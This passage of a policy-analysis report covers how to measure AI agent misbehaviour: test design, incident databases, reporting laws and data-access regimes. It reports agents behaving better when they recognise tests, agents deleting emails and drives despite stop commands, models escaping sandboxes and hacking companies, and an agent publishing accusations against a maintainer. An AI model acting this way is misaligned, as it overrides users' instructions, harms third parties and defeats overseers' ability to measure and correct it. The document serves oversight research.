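Even that might not have caught the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Short, uninterrupted test runs would never have triggered it. It passed code reviews by people and software, as well as several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic also spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and saw no decline. It found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set after the complaints. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 runs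 per round. An observatory's test set should therefore include long sessions, interruptions and pauses, and its staff should use the same version as the public, as Anthropic now intends more of its own staff to do.

User complaints can warn of drift, but they measure it poorly. In autumn 2025 more and more users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by the Codex team, describes an investigation that found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. More sessions had grown so long that the agent had to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy dropped with each summary. Users were also connecting more tools, while the team's tests favoured simple set-ups. A bug that made the agent switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

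Any of these causes would have lowered users' success without a change to the model. The team had kept old versions of the software, so it could test every release from version 0.40 onwards. It found no decline, which ruled out some other causes. It also improved the feedback command so that each complaint included the hardware that had handled the conversation. An observatory could ask operators to link complaints to logs in the same way, and use a rise in complaints to decide what to test next.

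### When the model or its owner recognises the test

A fixed test gets less trustworthy with use. The questions may end up in a later model's training data, so the model can reproduce the answers. A model may also behave more carefully than usual if it detects that a situation is artificial, perhaps because a simulated insurance company has three customers and no old emails.

An agent's ability to recognise tests can create a false trend. Suppose an agent does something forbidden in 2% of ordinary runs but in only 0.5% of runs that it recognises as tests. If one version recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 1.7%. If the next version recognises 80%, its measured rate is 0.8%. The observatory would report that the problem had roughly halved, although the rate in customers' ordinary runs is still 2%.

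The observatory could check whether agents behave differently in tests by comparing the results with real work. If violations fall by half in the tests but stay level in a random sample of customers' runs, the tests probably no longer reflect how agents behave in real work. The observatory could also mix test runs with real ones and ask people or another model to pick out the tests. If they do no better than chance, an agent will probably struggle to recognize the tests too, though a newer model may spot clues they missed. Building the tests from real runs, with the customers' details replaced, would remove many of these clues.

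The company that hosts the model may recognise a test even if the model doesn't. A customer who sends only the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a company could handle such requests differently. Wang and colleagues tried to fool their own test in a similar way, by training a small model to copy a larger one's choice of tools in 48 situations. The small model passed the test in those situations but failed it in 12 new ones. A company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In two such experiments, the tool test no longer detected the substitution when half the requests went to the genuine model.

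Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some situations private and replacing them regularly. This works well for checking a model's identity, because each round compares the hosted model with a trusted copy on the same questions. But it makes success harder to measure over years, because new tasks may be easier or harder than old ones. If an observatory replaces 200 of its 1,000 tasks and the agent scores 80% on the remaining tasks but 74% on the new ones, the average drops to 78.8% even though the agent hasn't changed. The observatory should therefore calculate each month's change using only the tasks that both rounds share. Small errors in each comparison will still add up over several years.

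A sealed reserve of tasks avoids that chain of comparisons. The observatory could write 5,000 tasks at the start, divide them randomly into ten blocks of 500, and open one block each year. Random assignment should make the blocks about equally difficult, and no model or company would have seen a block before its year. With one run per task and a success rate of about 80%, the difference between two years would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The company that hosts the model receives every question in a block when it is used, so the observatory could not use that block again as a secret test.

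The tasks would also age. If agents solved 99% of them by the fifth year, the reserve could still show a decline but little further progress. A claims task written in 2026 might involve software that no insurer still used. The observatory would then have to start a separate series of harder, newer tasks and run both series for at least a year before closing the old one.

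## Counting incidents: the Loss of Control Observatory, public databases and mandatory reports

A fixed set of test tasks can't show what goes wrong in ordinary use, and few users donate their logs, so outsiders learn about everyday failures mainly from incident reports. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted against the intentions of its user or operator, though each collection of reports defines the term differently. Some rely on users who post about failures, some on journalists, and some on companies that are legally required to report.

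### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from UK AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The Observatory looks for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs to meet only half of that definition. An agent that openly ignores an instruction or hides what it has done would qualify. The insurer's forbidden letter could count if the handler posted a clear screenshot of it.

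The observatory's software searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded posts that were clearly about something else. It kept 183,420, or 5.4%.

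A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post, including any text in the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A claim without a transcript or screenshot scores 2 at most. A score of 3 means that an ordinary mistake is at least as likely as scheming. A 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes a scheming-related explanation the more likely one, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, about one in 205.

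Several people often post about the same event, so the team removed duplicates in three stages. First, software grouped posts whose summaries used similar wording, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they fell within 60 days of each other and their texts were at least slightly similar. That left 690 groups. Finally, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts, which brought the total to 698 incidents. The paper calls this last stage manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

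Removing duplicates made a big difference for one incident, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. An OpenClaw agent had deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite repeated commands to stop. The review also separated six posts about Claude deleting data that the software had wrongly merged. They described six different events, from the loss of an app's files in December to the loss of a Downloads folder in March.

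The review seems to have made at least one mistake of its own. It counted five posts about the coding platform Replit as five incidents. By the paper's descriptions, two of them were follow-ups to incidents already on the list (a database deletion and a wiped codebase), and a third was a round-up of mistakes by several companies' agents, which leaves two events. The database deletion also closely matches one from July 2025, three months before the observatory's period began. Correcting these errors would remove only about three of the 698 incidents, but they show that the review dated incidents by when they were posted, not when they happened. An observatory should record both dates.

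The merging rule could cause larger undercounts as incidents become common. If 50 people lose files to the same fault in the same month, their posts will share a product, an action and much of their wording, and the software may merge them. Unless the review separates them, the count will grow more slowly than the number of people affected.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the model's scores, two experts scored 52 posts using the same instructions. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of nine language models, Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' agreed scores, with a kappa of 0.77.

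That is good agreement, but the test was easier than scoring posts for the observatory. The team chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than 1% of the posts Claude scored for the observatory reached 5. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts would probably not reveal it. Choosing the best of nine models on the same posts used to measure its performance also slightly overstates that performance. Having people read a random 200 of the 895 would give a much better estimate of how many are genuine.

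Most incidents only just reached the threshold:

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter scorer could have removed most of them. According to the instructions given to Claude, scores of 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends, but only 30 incidents in five months scored in that range, too few to show much of a trend. The published rise includes all incidents that scored 5 or higher.

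In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. In another case, Gemini was supposed only to make plans but reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. One authentic case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories. The observatory is most useful when it finds such cases, which researchers can then try to reproduce.

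A post often can't show why an agent misbehaved. Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs, when asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more serious harms they found may have come from misread instructions rather than a hidden goal. "The agent deleted files outside the project" is a better category for an observatory than "the agent schemed" because people can check it without guessing at the cause.

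### What a fivefold rise can mean

The observatory counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise that is too large to be explained by chance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two other series over the same period. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased only 1.3-fold, so more complaining about AI can't explain the whole rise in incidents.

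Both comparison series measure how much people post, and neither measures how many agents were running. The number of incidents in the count depends on three things:

counted incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share of incidents that someone posts with clear evidence

If the growth in screened posts is a fair measure of people's readiness to report, then the last term grew 1.7 times, and agent runs and incidents per run must together account for the remaining factor of 2.9.

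| Growth in agent runs | Change in incidents per run |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as many |
| Doubled | 1.4 times as many |
| Tripled | About the same |
| Grew fivefold | Down by about 40% |

Nobody has published the total number of agent runs. But the number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026, and downloads of public agent tools were growing much faster, although downloads don't directly measure runs. OpenClaw, which was involved in several of the best-known incidents, came out only in November 2025. A tripling of agent runs between October and March is therefore quite plausible, and would mean the average run was no more likely to go wrong than before.

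The 1.7 figure may also understate how much reporting changed. Coding agents usually show the commands they run, so a programmer can capture convincing evidence in one screenshot, while someone who suspects a chatbot of lying has less to show. As people moved from chatbots to agents, the share of complaints with clear evidence would have risen even if misbehaviour had not. The story about the deleted emails, which spread in the last month of the study, may also have prompted others to post similar experiences.

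Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and they accept that measuring those tendencies would require a denominator their method can't supply. They also expect the true number of incidents to be higher, because X attracts technology professionals, many people don't recognise or report strange behaviour, and company staff may not be free to publish transcripts. Some agents, like those on the German wiki, have no user watching, so nobody can take a screenshot.

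They nevertheless maintain that the counts can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling. That would hold only if people posted a steady share of incidents and the number of runs were known. The total still matters to whoever repairs the damage, because five times as many deleted databases means five times as much work, however many other runs went well.

### July 2026 and the total of 1,664

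The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, with AI systems deceiving users "at record pace". Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the exact count as 306, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 incidents that month.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
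| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

If the observatory used the same method throughout, the daily count in July was about the same as in February and March, not a record, and June was unusually low. Agent use almost certainly grew between March and July, so the number of posted incidents per run probably fell. That doesn't show that agents became safer, because people may have tired of posting about incidents such as deleted files. If the observatory changed its search terms or its scoring model between March and July, the counts from the two periods aren't comparable.

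News reports disagree about the period a larger figure covers. Daily News reports that the observatory had tracked a total of 1,664 incidents by August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone, although it also says monitoring began the previous November. The two readings differ only by the incidents from late 2025. There were at least 65 of these, the number from the first month, and at most 379, because 319 of the first 698 incidents came in the last month of the study.

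The figure is more likely to be a running total, because Daily News explicitly gives it as a total to date. If it stops at the end of July, about 500 incidents fell between mid-March and the end of May, or six a day, which is between the rates for June and July. If it covers only 2026, those weeks must have had between seven and 11 a day, which is also possible. Either way, the figure can't be a rate, and it would keep rising even if agents improved every month.

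Eastern Eye reports that most incidents did no significant harm, though a growing proportion were classed as higher severity. In one incident, an Australian gym member's agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could get in.

### Three databases built on published reports

Other collections start from news coverage. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, gathers "harms or near harms" from AI of every kind. Its editors group all reports about one event under a single incident number. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), but its incident numbers had reached only about 1,500. Counting each report as an incident would overstate the total about fourfold.

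In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July. Only 11 were in the agents and cybersecurity group. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search preserved cases that international news had missed, but it also raised Kosovo's count, so a chart of incidents by country would partly reflect where one editor had looked.

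The database can also be slow to add incidents. Summer Yue's emails were deleted on 23 February, but the incident appeared in the May to July batch, at least nine weeks later. Some incidents in the same batch dated from 2023 or earlier. Atherton reported in February that the database had added 108 incidents of all kinds between November 2025 and January 2026. The observatory found 698 in five months on X alone. Most of these harmed nobody seriously, so few journalists would have written about them.

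The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated system. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models identify events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could have ("hazards"). If articles about the same event lead to different labels, the monitor uses the most common one, so whether an event counts as an incident can depend on how journalists reported it.

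The OECD's monitor runs daily on events one to four days old. It is much faster than a team of editors, but later articles about the same event are likely to be counted as a separate incident, so a court case that revives interest in an old accident could add to the count. The methodology page gives the monitor's output as about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor held about 19,051 of them in November 2026. The OECD reported that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers printed more articles about AI stock prices.

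The third collection, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker, labels the AI Incident Database's cases by features such as type of risk and severity of harm, so it has the same gaps and delays as the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the labels on ten incidents. Two human reviewers agreed poorly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. After the team rewrote part of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the humans' level of agreement on all five sets of labels. But that is a low standard for severity, because the humans often disagreed, and the team tested the model on the same ten incidents it had used to improve the instructions. A rise in "severe" incidents on the tracker would need a closer look before anyone acted on it.

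| Collection | Source | Delay | What counts | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X | Potentially minutes | Clear evidence of disobedience or concealment, with or without harm | Software merges similar posts, followed by a review of larger groups |
| AI Incident Database | News and public submissions | Days to years | Harm or near harm | Editors group reports |
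| OECD monitor | News | One to four days | Actual or plausible harm | Models group similar events, but late articles may count again |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | At least as long as its source | Same as its source | Same as its source |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It offered its own definition but did not recommend it as a standard.

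### Three hundred incidents become one

When newspapers reported the observatory's July figures, the OECD's monitor created a single entry for more than 300 incidents, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The entry's automatically written explanation describes the harms as direct and significant and mentions injury to people through cyberattacks, although the observatory had stressed that most incidents did no significant harm.

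Adding the two collections would therefore combine 306 incidents with one entry about those same incidents. Comparing their trends would also be misleading. If the observatory found 600 incidents in a later month and newspapers again covered the findings, its monthly count would nearly double, while the OECD would again add only one entry.

The databases also divide up events differently. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot escaped researchers' test environments and reached systems on the internet. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) treats these escapes as one incident. The AI Incident Database gives a separate number to what appears to be one of them, in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a security test. That entry covers four runs and has 16 reports. The same events could be counted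 as one incident, as one per company or as one per run.

The insurer's 500 forbidden letters would also be undercounted. If one newspaper exposed them, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database would probably record one incident each. If five handlers posted screenshots in the same week, the observatory might count five incidents or merge them into one. An observatory for agents should store the number of runs, agents, users and companies involved in each event, so that it can count all 500 letters. It should also link its records to those of other collections, so that it doesn't count the letters again when a journalist writes about them.

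### Reports that the law requires

A legal duty to report can bring to light events that neither users nor journalists know about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives examples of what happens when there is no clear duty. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

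These are the main rules in the EU and the United States:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Two to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
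| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or set the price of health insurance. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system led to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report critical infrastructure disruption and widespread breaches, ten days to report deaths, and 15 days to report everything else.

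The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems by more than a year. Article 73's reporting duty falls on providers of those systems, so it has little effect until the requirements apply. A lack of Article 73 reports in 2026 would therefore not show that serious incidents were rare.

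OpenAI has already reported an incident under Article 55, telling the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and the Commission's guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents isn't binding.

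California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. The office is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so the law had produced no public statistics by the end of 2026.

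The summaries may be short, because Fischer and Presta judged that none of the escapes so far had clearly met California's definition, which is essentially the same as New York's and Illinois's. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of these may be trivial or come from tests, but a count that leaves out nearly all of them can't be used to estimate how often agents disobey.

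None of the insurer's 500 letters would have to be reported under SB 53, because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models and nobody was hurt. An agent that only drafts claims letters probably isn't high-risk under the EU's rules either. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Rules that cover only frontier developers would also miss an incident with such a model, so *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents.

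Overlapping laws will also create duplicate reports. From 2027, a company might have to report the same escape to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Unless the four authorities share an incident number, people relying on their anonymised summaries could count one event four times.

### Yellow Card and the reports that never arrive

The UK has collected voluntary reports about medicines since 1964. Under the Yellow Card scheme, doctors, pharmacists and patients tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects, without having to prove that the medicine caused them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the scheme to argue that reports can be valuable even when not every one can be verified. The comparison is fair for spotting new problems, but the regulator can also use prescription numbers as a rough denominator, and the observatory has no similar figure.

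Most side effects are never reported to such schemes. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent anywhere from about six to 50 cases. If the same range applied to the observatory's 306 incidents in July, the true number would be between 1,700 and 15,300. There is no particular reason to think it does, and reporting could well be rarer for agents, since a user whose file is deleted seldom consults a professional who might report it, as a patient might consult a doctor.

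Medicines regulators have a way to look for problems without knowing how many people take a drug. They compare the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all the others:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention a reaction / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

An observatory could do the same for agents. If 40 of 100 reports about one agent involve deleted data, compared with 60 of 600 reports about all other agents, the ratio is 40% / 10%, or 4. The result doesn't depend on how many people use the agent or how readily they complain, provided they are as likely to report one kind of fault as another. A high ratio is only a reason to investigate, because a coding agent has more files to delete than a shopping agent, and one widely shared story can bring in dozens of similar reports. The ratio also can't show that an agent is bad at everything,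 because every kind of report would rise together.

To estimate incident rates from reports, an observatory has to measure repeatedly what share of incidents people report, because that share can change, just as the share of flu patients who visit a clinic can. If the insurer's mail server showed 500 forbidden letters in November and handlers had reported 25 of them, the share would be 5%, and each report would represent about 20 letters.

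## Data access: the EU's Digital Services Act and the FDA's Sentinel system

The insurer must let someone count its forbidden letters before an observatory can learn what share of them handlers reported. Two existing schemes get answers from companies' private records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, the largest platforms must give data to approved researchers. In the Sentinel system, run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), health insurers keep their data and run the FDA's queries themselves.

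### Who must give access, and to whom

Article 40 of the DSA applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large" online platforms or search engines. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports 28 designated services.

Researchers can ask these companies for data that is already public on their services, such as posts anyone can read. The article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires companies to supply this data in real time where technically possible. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Their research must concern "systemic risks", such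 as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or minors.

Internal data, such as records of which posts each user saw, are open only to vetted researchers. They must meet the same conditions, and must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator that vets them is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base. For most of the big platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

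### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets the timetable for access to internal data. When a coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the form of access, and when access starts and ends. The company can then object.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
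|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Company and coordinator | 40 working days |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, nearly eight months pass before a researcher sees a single record, not counting extensions or lawsuits.

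A company can't refuse a request outright, and it can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would create serious weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The company pays for any mediation, and the coordinator doesn't have to accept the outcome.

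The delay matters more because an observatory would face it repeatedly. Each approval covers one research project at one company and ends on a set date. To compare five companies over ten years, an observatory would need five applications at the start and more whenever its access ran out.

### Requests, refusals and the fine on X

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by 20 May 2026, but no researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Coordinators and companies had met the day before to prepare for the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026).

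Two accounts from September disagree about whether any researchers had received vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Twelve days later, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, reported that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS had said in a conference talk that coordinators had approved no requests. AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving data, or Weller may have missed an approval. Either way, vetted access was still very rare almost a year after applications opened.

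*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused request to TikTok for data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions, including proof that the team's members were researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had sent documents that were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

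The team applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, so later applicants may do better. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure that involves the whole university, including its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. A small observatory would need to budget for that work.

Access to public data is easier to get, but it depends heavily on the company. According to reported figures, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One breach was that X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public posts with their own software, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two concerned misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive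 of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years since the duty first applied to X. An observatory that lost its data in a similar dispute would have a gap of several years in its series.

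Other companies have sued to escape designation. The shopping site Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its users counted, because the rest had not been exposed to goods from outside sellers. The General Court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million, since Zalando could not tell the two groups apart. Amazon also lost, and both companies have appealed. In October 2026 the court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat. These rulings make it harder for a company to avoid Article 40 by counting its users narrowly.

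### What the designation of ChatGPT covers

One AI assistant, ChatGPT, now falls under Article 40. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Act has no category for agents, so no service has been designated as one.

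It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that much of its use involves no web search and that the Commission has not separated ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The same argument might extend to functions that act for the user, but no regulator or court has settled the question.

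From January, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The delegated regulation also lets them request data on experiments with new features, logs of changes to moderation systems and records of individual users' activity. An observatory would have to connect its question to a systemic risk. For example, it might present unauthorised purchases by an agent as a threat to consumer protection, which the Act includes among the rights at stake. A request for a count of every ignored instruction would be harder to justify. The right to access public data would help little, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

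The Digital Services Act's data-access rules would not cover the insurer's claims agents, which are neither a platform nor a search engine. The Act's threshold of 45 million users is also a poor measure of agent activity, because it counts users rather than runs. If each such insurer had 10,000 users and a million agent runs a month, it would take 4,500 insurers to reach the threshold, and together they would be carrying out 4.5 billion runs a month.

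### Why reports made before release are not enough

The EU's AI Act covers more agents than the DSA, but it was not designed to supply continuous data about them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act relies too heavily on assessments before release, information from providers and occasional oversight. That approach assumes that regulators can tell where a system begins and ends when it goes on sale and that its risks then stay fairly stable, but agents adapt, use new tools and work in settings their makers never tested.

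The paper's main example is an agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An early version lost money in the company's offices. A later one, with better models and a second agent as its manager, did much better there. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the improved system at its headquarters, the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A report based on the tests in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted this.

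Earlier tests with more hostile customers might have exposed the weakness, so the vending machine case alone doesn't prove that assessments before release are useless. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. But many agents are not high-risk under the Act, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even when the rules apply, the provider will do the monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues make a strong case that regulators need a way to watch agents in use, but a reporting duty alone would not give regulators comparable records from many operators.

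### How Sentinel sends the question to the data

The FDA had a similar problem with medicines, because a trial before approval may include only a few thousand patients. In 2007 Congress ordered the agency to build a system for monitoring drugs already on sale that would cover 100 million people by July 2012. A pilot called Mini-Sentinel met the target, and the full system followed in 2016. By around 2020, its records contained more than 300 million patient identifiers, though someone who had changed insurer could appear more than once. The system was still receiving new data on only about 70 million people.

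The organisations that take part in Sentinel, mostly health insurers, first convert their records into a common data model, a set of tables with the same columns and codes everywhere, covering enrolment, prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures. A coordinating centre in Boston then writes one program for each question and sends it to all of them. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and normally returns only totals, which the centre adds up. Patients' full records stay with the organisations.

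The same method would work for agents. Suppose an observatory asks three operators how many runs their agents made in November, and in how many of them the agent sent a letter that someone had told it to hold:

| Operator | Runs | Runs with a forbidden letter | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| A bank | 400,000 | 120 | 0.03% |
| A travel agency | 100,000 | 180 | 0.18% |
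| Total | 1,500,000 | 800 | 0.053% |

The observatory needs three rates and their three counts, but no letters. It needs the counts because a simple average of the three rates would be 0.087%, well above the true figure.

### A question about bleeding

Dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, went on sale in the United States in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The FDA soon received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin. Both drugs can cause bleeding, but doctors had known this about warfarin for decades and had less reason to report another case. The FDA could not tell from the reports alone whether dabigatran carried a higher risk of bleeding or people were just reporting it more often, and reports about AI agents have the same limitation.

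Mini-Sentinel's data included how many patients had started each drug, so the FDA could compare bleeding rates. In 2012 the agency announced that bleeding in the brain or digestive tract was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. The surge in reports of bleeding among dabigatran users probably came from a change in reporting.

This first analysis did not adjust for differences between the patients taking each drug. In 2014 the FDA published a study that did, covering more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Dabigatran users had far less bleeding in the brain, but about 28% more major bleeding in the digestive tract. The pilot correctly showed that the reports exaggerated the problem, but it missed the higher risk of digestive-tract bleeding. An observatory that compared two agents by their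 totals could make the same mistake if one of them received harder tasks, so its queries should return separate totals for each kind of task.

The insurance records Sentinel uses have other weaknesses. They leave out people without insurance, most medicines bought without a prescription, and habits such as smoking. They arrive months late, and because they exist to get bills paid, a recorded diagnosis may be wrong. When Sarah Cutrona and colleagues compared about 140 recorded heart attacks with hospital charts, the charts confirmed 86%. An observatory would similarly need people at each operator to check a random sample of runs.

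The incentives also differ. Health insurers did not make dabigatran and had little reason to hide its side effects, whereas an AI company that ran an observatory's query would be counting its own product's failures. Businesses that buy agents, such as the insurer, are closer to Sentinel's partners, although they too might face complaints from customers. The observatory should therefore send the same query to the agents' buyers and to the company that hosts the model, then compare their totals.

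### The terms of a data access agreement

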